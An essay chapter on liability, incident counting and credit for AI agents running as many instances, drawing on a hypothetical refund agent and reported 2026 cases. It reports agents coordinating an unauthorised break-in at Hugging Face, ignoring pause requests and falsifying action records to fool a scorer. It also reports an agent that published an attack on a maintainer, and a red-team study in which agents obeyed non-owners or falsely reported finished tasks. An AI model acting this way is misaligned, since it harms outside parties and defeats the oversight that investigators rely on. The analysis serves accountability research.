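The US government has said it would rather rely on lawsuits than new rules for AI. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Legal experts doubt that existing law makes creators liable in this way. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent breaks into a computer on its own. The law professor Gabriel Weil warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law."

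A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' ability to hack. A draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Neither was law in early December 2026. Under a narrower Colorado rule, courts hearing discrimination claims about important automated decisions divide fault between developers and deployers according to how much each was to blame.

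The case for putting more liability on developers is strongest when the fault is in the model's weights. If the same failure happens once a month at each of 500 retailers, it looks like a freak event to each one, but a developer that collected their reports would see 500 failures a month. The developer can also correct all the instances it controls at once. Nguyen and colleagues add an argument from Justice Roger Traynor's opinion in a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle: a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost over everyone who buys the product. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds that the remaining gaps in liability mostly concern developers.

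Developers, however, do not see most of what deployers do with their models. If the developer had to pay for promises that came from the retailer's instruction sheet, the retailer would have less reason to test its next sheet. Participants in the Singapore discussion compared developers to suppliers of raw materials, who are responsible for the quality of the steel but not for the bridge, and to universities, which are not responsible for what their graduates do. Heavy liability could also slow innovation and drive out small developers. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own proposal but think the benefits justify it.

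The developer is more like the maker of a component than like a university, which cannot retrain all its graduates overnight. A component maker can be liable for the part it designed without being liable for everything its customers build. The experiments that separate a fault in the weights from a misleading sheet would then also show how the companies should divide the cost. These experiments take time and require access to the model, so the victim should not have to wait for the results. It seems fairer to let her claim from either company, and have the two settle their shares afterwards, than to make her prove where the fault was.

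Companies can also agree in advance how to divide liability. Some developers promise to cover their customers' losses from copyright claims, and banks negotiate special terms because they are directly liable for failures in their AI systems. Smaller deployers often have to accept the developer's terms. A contract between developer and deployer cannot take away the rights of someone who never signed it, such as the publishers in Munich.

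Whatever the contract specifies, a fault in the weights can produce claims everywhere at once. If one flaw caused losses of $60,000 at each of 500 retailers, a developer that had agreed to cover them would owe $30 million. Insurers usually rely on accidents being mostly independent, so they may charge a lot for this risk or refuse to cover it. A retailer should therefore find out before signing whether the developer could pay all its customers in the same month.

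## Incident analysis and the choice of what to count

Incident analysis, a routine practice in aviation and healthcare, means finding out what caused a harm so that people can prevent the next one. When many instances of one model are running, the investigator also has to decide what counts as one incident. If the same bad refunds appear at 500 retailers in one month, for example, they may be 500 separate accidents or the result of one flaw. How the investigator counts them affects the reported failure rate, whom the company must tell and what it repairs.

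### Three kinds of cause

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods for investigating human error to AI agents. They sort causes into three categories:

- *System factors* are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next: its training data and feedback, the learning method, the standing instructions and the scaffold. In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI thought that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have caused this in combination.
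- *Contextual factors* are the task, tools and information in a particular use. A support agent that normally looks up a customer's orders may give generic advice when the lookup service is refusing requests.
- *Cognitive errors* are failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry the action out. Ezell and colleagues identify these errors from an agent's outputs and behaviour, and do not assume that it thinks as people do.

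System and contextual factors make a cognitive error likely, and the error leads to the harm. In the refund trace, agent 2's omission was a cognitive error, agent 1's incomplete request was a contextual factor, and a one-line limit in agent 2's instructions would be a system factor. All three findings can be true at once, and each suggests a different repair.

An investigator needs different records to test for each:

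| Records | What they mainly reveal | What the retailer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs: prompts, outside information, reasoning, replies and actions | Contextual factors and cognitive errors | Whether agent 2 ever saw the condition about members |
| System documentation and access: versions, settings and logs of changes | System factors | Whether anyone changed the model or instructions that week |
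| Tool information: versions, permissions, results and errors | Contextual factors | Whether the lookup tool returned an old policy |

Access to the same version of the system also lets investigators rerun the incident, which helps with all three categories.

A system factor can originate outside the weights. The retailer's new instruction sheet counts as a system factor because it was the same for 1,000 instances, but the retailer wrote it. An investigator who records only "system factor" has not said which company should act. Ezell and colleagues admit that the distinction between system and context can be unclear, and advise choosing whichever category best helps to find a fix.

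Companies keep some of these records longer than others. In 2025 Anthropic stored its business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers could arrange for it to store nothing. If a refund customer complains after six weeks, the conversation may be gone while the model's documentation is still available. Investigators who start late will therefore find it easier to identify a fault in the system than an unusual event in one run, even if that event was the real cause.

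### Two hundred incidents or one

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definition Ezell and colleagues use, defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance "or series of events" in which one or more AI systems lead to harm. The retailer could therefore describe the same night in several ways:

| What the retailer counts | Count | Rate | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
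| Each forbidden promise | 200 incidents | 2% of conversations | End the run and correct the promise |
| The night's failure as a whole | 1 incident | 1 that night | Suspend refunds and investigate |
| The new instruction sheet | 1 defect | 19% of conversations that used it | Change the instructions |
| A weakness in the weights | 1 defect | Unknown until other companies report | Retrain the model or withdraw it |

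The choice of what to count can reverse a trend. Suppose a correction halves the rate of forbidden promises to 1%, while Ava's business grows to 40,000 conversations a night. The number of forbidden promises rises from 200 to 400, so a manager who counts promises will think the correction failed. A manager who watches the rate will think it worked, and one who counts defects will see no change, because the defect remains.

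Incident counts hide a common cause when they are too fine and separate causes when they are too coarse. Ezell and colleagues cite an example from Paeth and colleagues, in which one self-driving vehicle has two crashes that cause similar injuries. In one, it fails to detect that another vehicle is braking, and in the other, it misidentifies a stop sign. A database that files both under "vehicle collision" would hide that the two failures need different fixes.

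The retailer can avoid most of this by making one entry for each promise, with separate fields for the wider incident and the suspected defect. It can still total the 200 entries, whereas it couldn't recover the individual promises from a single entry that reads "Ava overpaid, $60,000". To calculate the 19%, it also needs a record of the 810 conversations in which an instance had the new sheet and made no forbidden promise. Public databases of AI incidents usually lack this information because they rely on news stories and voluntary reports. They may list many failures of one model without showing how often it ran.

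### What reporting laws leave open

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), they have 15 days from discovering it, or less if somebody is in imminent danger. Such incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the law sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

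The law does not specify how to count incidents that involve many instances. Suppose a model evades its developer's control, and 60 instances in different places each cause one death. The deaths pass the threshold for catastrophe if they count as a single incident, but not if they count as 60 separate ones. The developer must report the deaths in either case, but it could owe one report or 60. The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty for a large developer at $1 million per violation, so a large developer that reported nothing might face a maximum of $1 million or $60 million. It is also unclear when the 15-day reporting period starts, since the developer may discover the first death in January and the connection between all 60 in March.

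Under the text of SB 53 that Counsel Stack reproduces, the incident reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It need not cover how many instances took part or whether other companies run the same weights. The Office of Emergency Services then gives the governor and legislature anonymised yearly totals, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Those totals will mean little if one developer reports 60 incidents where another would report one.

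The law also did not cover the best-known incident of its first year, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called the omission a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws with their own incident-reporting rules, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

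Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents". These are incidents in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The definition refers to a system, so it leaves open whether 200 failures of one system count as one incident. A 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice asked companies for the chain of events and a root cause analysis. That should lead investigators to look beyond the instance that acted last, though Ezell and colleagues noted at the time that the EU had not described how to do the analysis. Neither law would probably require anyone to report Ava's refunds, since the loss was purely financial.

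### An agent with an anonymous operator

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post that attacked his motives and accused him of prejudice against AI contributors.

The post was easy to attribute to the agent's account, but at first nobody knew who was running the agent. The operator later came forward anonymously and denied having told it to write the post. The operator also released the file that defined the agent's character, which included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down. The file makes the persona a plausible cause but doesn't prove it. The operator couldn't explain how some lines had got into the file, and said the agent had used several models from different companies, so it is uncertain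 which weights produced the post. Nearly all the evidence about the operator's role comes from the operator, who had a reason to minimise it. Someone could test the persona explanation by giving several models the same rejection with and without the file.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that gives a model tools, memory and a set of files describing its character and instructions. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 20 researchers tried to break six OpenClaw agents over two weeks. The agents could edit their own instruction files during conversations. An agent's persona on the day of an incident may therefore differ from the one its owner wrote, so an investigator needs every earlier version of the files to find out who changed what.

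Shapira and colleagues distinguish an agent's *owner*, who sets it up and controls its permissions, from the *provider* of the model and from *non-owners*, who only talk to it. Several of their 11 main cases involved agents that obeyed non-owners or accepted a false identity. If a log records only the displayed name, investigators could blame an owner for a non-owner's order.

In one case, an agent that had no tool for deleting a single email disabled its own email program to protect a secret. It did not properly check whether the secret was gone. The owner's setup, the provider's training and the person who wanted secrecy could all have contributed. Shapira and colleagues use "responsibility" only for people and institutions, and they conclude that who should answer for such harms is unresolved.

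The study is good evidence that these failures can happen, but it does not measure how often they happen or show which model is safer. The four agents on one chat server used Kimi K2.5, and the two on the other used Claude Opus, so any difference between the two groups could come from the model or from the people and other agents on the server.

### One intrusion, two models and 700 agents

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported a break-in by "an autonomous AI agent system" (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the company did not yet know which model was behind the attack. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) attributed it to "a combination of OpenAI models" that it had been testing. A later Hugging Face timeline still described one agent,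 driven by several models, and counted about 17,600 actions.

The count of agents rose once outsiders could read the logs. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Hugging Face could reasonably describe them as one attacker, because it had to stop whatever was in its systems. OpenAI needed the larger count to understand how agents it meant to isolate had come to work together.

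The evidence was enough to identify the company, and so to establish thin identity, before anyone had told the instances apart. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI found in its own investigation. According to OpenAI's technical report, the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account also appeared in both companies' evidence.

Wijk and colleagues traced some acts to single instances by matching messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They identified the agent that started the main message board, another that found working credentials for Hugging Face, and a third that first ran commands on the company's servers and then helped coordinate the attack. Other instances refused to take part, and one of them called the attack "clearly unethical".

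A list of individual acts would also miss how the agents coordinated. One agent inherited another's notes and assigned work to hundreds of others. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received assignments that led back to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause. The agents were more of a group than Ava's separate copies are, but less unified than a well-run team.

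How common the misconduct was depends on the denominator. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was spreading, more than 90% joined it. Of the 1,200 that ever used the board, about 58% did. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and if the total was 20,000, 3.5% took part. Most of the other agents apparently never had the choice because they never found the board, so the lowest figure does not show that they were well behaved.

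About 95% of the attackers were instances of one internal research model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. That share alone does not show that the research model was more likely to attack, because it may also have made up 95% of the agents launched. Wijk and colleagues' search for agents that had used the board allows a better comparison, since it found 1,074 instances of the research model and 122 of Sol. If 95% of 700 attackers ran on the research model, roughly 62% of its instances on the board joined the attack, compared with 29% of Sol's. This suggests a real difference between the models, although their instances may also have had different tasks, budgets or starting times.

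The weights are only part of the explanation. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI also ran the test without its usual safeguards. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and scaffold of its public ChatGPT product, attempts to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. This is strong evidence that the set-up mattered, but the instructions and scaffold changed together, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the instructions or persona from that of the scaffold.

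OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, so it could not pass the fault to another company. By its own account, a training run had rewarded complex cheating, and a team had noticed some of the unauthorised activity in late May. After an alert on 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning, which it was not using on these tests, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the safeguards or how the behaviour arose in training, so these findings rest mostly on OpenAI's word. They are fairly credible because they count against OpenAI, but the company may have left out other damaging facts.

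OpenAI's remedies also covered several levels. It stopped the test runs, disabled the test, rebuilt compromised systems, and ended all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. Retiring that one model would not have been enough, because on 19 July agents running on a different internal model had found material that earlier agents left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

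### Agents' accounts of their own errors

Asking the instance why it made a bad promise is the quickest way to investigate, but the answer may be fluent and wrong. The instance produces its explanation by generating more text from its context, and it may have no access to what in its weights or training produced the promise. If the retailer asks a fresh instance, it has only the transcript to go on.

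Agents can be wrong even about plain facts. The agent that started the message board at OpenAI later concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. Wijk and colleagues found that it had apparently missed its own role in inspiring them. In several of Shapira and colleagues' cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed they had not.

Agents may also tamper with the evidence. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed contained falsified records of actions. The falsifications they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning suggested that the agents wanted to fool an automated scorer rather than a human investigator. More skilful falsifications would have been harder to find, so the true number could be higher.

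Using another AI to read the logs does not remove the problem. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and warned that its summaries might be too charitable.

Reasoning that an agent wrote before it acted is more useful than an explanation it gives afterwards. One agent at OpenAI wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, then considered its goal. This suggests that the agent made an error in decision-making rather than failing to see the problem. But Ezell and colleagues caution that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer.

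The retailer should therefore treat what Ava says about itself as a hypothesis to test. If an instance explains that it made an exception because the customer was bereaved, the retailer can rerun the conversation without the mention of bereavement. If the promises continue at the same rate, the explanation was wrong.

### A record of Ava's refunds

Suppose the retailer has tested a second model on the same conversations, and that model made forbidden promises 0.1% of the time with the old instruction sheet and 5% of the time with the new one. The incident record could begin with facts that do not depend on how anyone counts agents: in one night, there were 200 forbidden promises of $300 each across 10,000 conversations. It could then give a separate finding for each level and list the questions the retailer could not answer.

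| Level | Finding | Evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | 200 made a forbidden promise, and 190 of these had the new sheet | Conversation logs | Contact each customer |
| Group | No sign of coordination | The instances had no shared log and could not exchange messages | None |
| Persona | The Ava character made no clear difference | With the character removed, 19% of reruns still ended in a promise | None |
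| Model | More easily misled by the new sheet than the second model | 19% compared with 5% in the same conversations | Send the cases to the developer |
| Deployer | Introduced a misleading sheet without a trial | Log of changes, no test results on file, and the second model's rise from 0.1% to 5% | Withdraw the sheet and test its replacement |
| Developer | Unknown whether it had seen this weakness before | The retailer cannot see its tests or other customers' reports | Ask for both |
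| Users | One customer used a forged email, and the logs show no other deception | Conversation logs and a check with the supposed sender | Verify emails that grant exceptions |
| Not explained | Nine promises made with the old sheet | Reruns produce such promises about 0.1% of the time | Keep the logs and watch the rate |

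## Credit for discoveries made by many instances

Suppose instead that 200 instances of Ava had each noticed that a courier was overcharging the retailer by $300. The retailer would again have to decide whether to thank the instances, the model, the persona or the companies. Much of the reasoning about blame also applies to credit. If any instance would have noticed the overcharge with the same invoice in its context, the finding is evidence of an ability in the weights. If the instances noticed it only because an employee had told them where to look, she deserves part of the credit.

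Unlike blame, credit usually goes to whoever was first. The second factory to poison a river is as guilty as the first, but the second person to prove a theorem may get little credit. Credit also combines causing a result, understanding it, vouching for it, and owning the rights or prizes that come with it. A mathematician working alone normally does all four, but when thousands of instances find a proof, a different candidate for credit may do each one.

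### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. A $1 million Millennium Prize Problem asks whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can, with speeds in the fluid growing without limit in a finite time under a smooth outside force. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language for checking proofs.

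OpenAI did not name one instance as the discoverer, and doing so might not mean much. Suppose the proof needed one key idea, and each of the 10,000 agents had an independent 0.05% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one would find it is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The agent that found it first would have been lucky, and the chance is practically the same with 9,999 agents, so without that agent another would almost certainly have found the idea.

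The real agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on the problem, so they were not independent. That is a reason to credit the group, including agents whose own approaches failed. OpenAI's staff used the company's Codex tool to collect the most useful insights from each group of agents and pass them to other groups. A Shapley division could give every agent a share of the credit, but the shares would again depend on how one counts the agents.

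The model made the proof possible, but the staff replaced it with a further trained version partway through, so at least two sets of weights contributed. The staff also chose the problems, starting agents on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. After nearly 100 agents solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, the staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort cost millions of dollars. OpenAI acted like a research director who picks the problem, pays for the work and redirects the team, without necessarily writing any of the argument.

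Two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already developed the strategy behind the proof. They combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down, but the prize problem requires a smooth outside force, and theirs was not smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* quotes neither as claiming the new result. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story.

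### The dispute with Buckmaster

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been using several companies' models, including OpenAI's, to work on the same family of problems. By 22 August they had a computer-checked proof that the Euler equations can break down under an outside force. They planned to write it up more elegantly, but after OpenAI heard about the proof, Buckmaster and Alpöge released it about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement.

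According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. He also appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have had access to work the pair had done with its models. OpenAI replied that it had heard only a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released. OpenAI's Euler proof was different from theirs and covered the case with no outside force, but its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method.

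The similarity is weak evidence of copying, because both teams relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published work. Shared details that appear in no published paper would be stronger evidence. OpenAI offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge its prompts, but prompts do not show what a model learned in training. The company wrote that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) that OpenAI had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months. Both statements can be true if the data were older or came from another product.

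Even by OpenAI's account, Buckmaster and Alpöge helped cause the discovery, because the rumour about their work prompted OpenAI to begin. Believing that a hard problem is within reach makes it easier to justify spending millions of dollars on it. But the pair had not solved the prize problem at that point, and prompting a search is different from finding the answer. OpenAI recognises their priority for the Euler equations with an outside force and claims Navier–Stokes for itself. That division seems fair for the proofs unless evidence emerges that OpenAI used the pair's unpublished work. Terence Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* that on 20 November the pair released a proof that Navier–Stokes solutions can break down with no outside force.

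The candidates therefore contributed in different ways:

| Candidate | Caused the result? | Understands it? | Can vouch for it? | Can own the rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instance with the key idea | Yes, but another would probably have found it | Perhaps its own part | No | No |
| All the agents | Yes, together | Unclear | No | No |
| The model | Yes, in at least two versions | Can probably explain the proof | No | No |
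| OpenAI | Yes, by choosing, steering and paying | Through staff who study the proof | Yes | Yes, but it is not claiming the prize |
| Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | Yes, through their method | Probably better than most | For their own papers | For their own papers |
| Buckmaster and Alpöge | Through the rumour; anything more is in dispute | Probably | For their own papers | For their own papers |

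### Who signs the paper

Mathematicians and companies have not agreed on how to credit AI models for discoveries. Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) that OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. It states that credit and responsibility belong to humans and "should not be given to automated systems". Alper, Barany and colleagues, who drafted the declaration, worry that models repeat ideas from published work without citing the people who had them.

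In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI argues that it would be misleading to claim human authorship of a proof that an AI system generated entirely. Its staff prepared the manuscripts and take responsibility for their correctness, but they attribute the arguments to the system.

A company's name alone on a paper doesn't show who did what. When OpenAI signed an earlier paper, on a problem posed by Paul Erdős, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow compared it with the paper that verified the Higgs boson. In Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), he notes that the physicists signed as the "ATLAS Collaboration" but listed nearly 3,000 people at the end, and he thinks OpenAI should do the same if it publishes. He would not credit OpenAI when an outsider uses a released model to solve a problem, since the model is then a tool. On that view,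 a developer could be an author of one paper and only be mentioned in a later one, even if the same weights produced both results.

Listing "Claude" as an author makes it unclear what counts as one author. Two papers by Claude, unlike two by the same human, may come from different weights and have no instance in common. Suppose a conference accepts at most five papers per author. If Claude is one author, its users could fill that quota within minutes, but if each instance is an author, the limit has no effect. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large computer science publisher, avoids both problems by requiring every author to be an identifiable human. Its rules, reproduced in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, also prohibit collective authorship, so they exclude "OpenAI" as well as "Claude".

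Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* found that the share of new math papers acknowledging AI's help rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. AI was credited with a substantial research contribution in 6% of August's new papers. By late November, about half disclosed some AI contribution, according to Quanta Magazine. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 031* that the mathematician Max Lieblich would treat these contributions like human ones, with co-authorship for substantive work and thanks for assistance.

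### Whether an author must be able to answer for the work

Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which excludes AI tools from authorship because they "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work". *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship* (Bjerre, 2026) similarly treats an author as the person who can answer for a text, even if she is not its only origin. Under this standard, someone can delegate much of the work to AI and remain an author, as long as she can judge the work and take responsibility for it.

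Levy replies in *AI Authorship* (2024) that many human co-authors do not meet the standard either. A statistician on a large medical paper may barely understand the hypothesis, while the lead author may be unable to check the statistics. If journals accept those people as authors, Levy argues, it is arbitrary to exclude an AI that contributed as much. This is a persuasive argument against requiring every author to answer for everything, but it does not show that a paper needs no one to answer for it. Levy accepts that papers should still have some human authors for now.

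"Answering" can also mean explaining the work or bearing the consequences if it is wrong. A fresh instance with the proof in its context might answer a referee's questions better than a human co-author could. But it has no job or reputation to lose, and the instances that wrote the proof may have stopped running. Its signature therefore offers little of the usual assurance.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers imagines a future AI that chooses its own problems and has its proofs checked by computer, which would leave a human nothing to take credit or responsibility for. Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational, really!* quotes this argument and reports that Thomas Hales agrees. Its author, Michael Harris, who helped draft the Leiden Declaration, answers that an author must intend to be one. If a pile of blocks fell and spelled out a proof, the blocks would not be its author. Harris adds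 that deciding who counts as an author is ultimately political, because authorship is a social convention. In *AI ethicist Sven Nyholm discusses authorship, consciousness, and governing smart machines* (Miller, 2026), the philosopher Sven Nyholm accepts that some texts will have no author.

Gowers's argument works better for correctness than for the other things an author vouches for. Lean can check that each step follows, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem and that the proof credits the right people. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that, according to experts, two of the company's ten results used ideas from recent papers without proper citation. One of them, Stephen Miller, said that OpenAI had effectively plagiarised an argument he had published with a collaborator in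 2016. Another, Francesco Fournier-Facio, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to credit earlier work properly but that the company's publicity had exaggerated the results. OpenAI corrected its announcement and promised small updates to the paper. No instance was in a position to receive those complaints and act on them, so somebody else had to.

### Human inventors and guided searches

Patent law in the US, the UK and Germany has a firmer rule, which is that an inventor must be human. Stephen Thaler applied for patents in many countries on a food container and a flashing light, and named an AI system called DABUS as the inventor. A US appeals court ruled against him in 2022, and the UK Supreme Court did the same in 2023. Germany's Federal Court of Justice also required a human inventor in 2024, but let Thaler name himself and mention that he had used DABUS. South Africa granted him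 a patent in 2021, but its patent office does not examine applications the way the American and British offices do. The US patent office replaced its guidance on AI in November 2025 and kept the human requirement. The office treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment, and asks whether a person conceived the invention.

Under this rule, neither one instance, nor 10,000 instances, nor the model qualifies. The outcome depends on how much the people did. Legal Theory Blog's *Kim on Authorship in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that US copyright law has also long assumed a human author.

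A discovery in September 2026 shows how hard it can be to establish what people contributed. Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system scientists adapted for gene editing. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work. The team had shared that work with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had given the search more guidance than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026), that it does not train Claude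 on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them.

Credit for the discovery depends on what the agents were told. If the staff asked only for something new and interesting, the agents largely decided what to look for. If the staff described the features of the enzyme system in advance, the agents carried out a large and useful search for something people already had in mind. If those features came from the Copenhagen team, that team deserves credit however many agents searched. Anthropic could test its account by repeating the search several times with only the most general instruction. If new instances kept finding the same system, that would show they did not need detailed guidance, although it would not rule out that the original search had some.

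### How agents divide credit between themselves

Agents' answers about who deserves the credit may be biased, although asking them would be quick. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment with 800 agents in 400 pairs. All ran on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and were instructed to be cautious, neutral or risk-seeking. Each agent in a pair chose one of nine locations for gathering food. Locations further along offered more food but a greater risk of capture by a predator. The pair went to the midpoint of its two choices and shared the result equally. After each of 60 rounds, each agent rated its own responsibility for the outcome relative to its partner's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

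The agents claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, by 0.031 on average, compared with 0.081 among 764 people who had done the same task. The agents also took more responsibility when they had made the riskier choice. For each step further along than its partner, an agent claimed 0.049 more of the credit after a success and 0.036 more of the blame after a capture. For people, the increase was larger for blame (0.066) than for credit (0.042).

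The bias is small, and the experiment used one fairly old model in a simple game. Still, the bias appeared even between instances with identical weights, which differed only in their contexts and, in most pairs, their attitude to risk. The agents' judgements were also only weakly related to how far they had compromised, so Okada and colleagues warn against relying on such reports for oversight. A company dividing credit among 10,000 agents should start from the logs of what they did.

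### Claiming successes and disowning harms

An AI company that claims credit for its software's successes should not always have to accept liability for its harms. One reader of Silicon Reckoner argues in a comment that it should, because whoever takes credit for a publication's good points should also take the blame for its bad ones. But a developer that chose a problem, steered the agents and paid for the work can deserve credit for the proof without deserving blame for refunds that a retailer's instruction sheet caused. The developer is consistent if it applies the same test to both: what it chose, what it could foresee and what it could have changed.

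The rule against choosing the unit to suit the result applies to developers as much as to the retailer. OpenAI has followed it fairly consistently, describing both the Hugging Face break-in and the Navier–Stokes proof as the work of its models. It also accepts responsibility for the correctness of proofs it credits to its system. One of the Leiden Declaration's drafters called this stance clever politics, "all responsibility and no credit". But OpenAI gives up little by crediting a system it built and hopes to sell.

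Chance is a poor excuse for a developer here, as it was in the case of the refunds. A developer that runs 10,000 instances to look for a proof is counting on a few of them to do something exceptional, since the proof only has to be found once. It therefore cannot dismiss a rare harm as a fluke.

A company may also have reasons to describe one discovery in two ways. To get a patent, it needs to show that its staff conceived the invention, but its publicity is more impressive if it credits the AI. The best protection against such inconsistency is a record like the one the retailer made for the refunds, covering the model versions, the instructions, any help from staff and the runs that found nothing. Anthropic could answer much of Mestre's doubt about the enzyme by publishing such a record.
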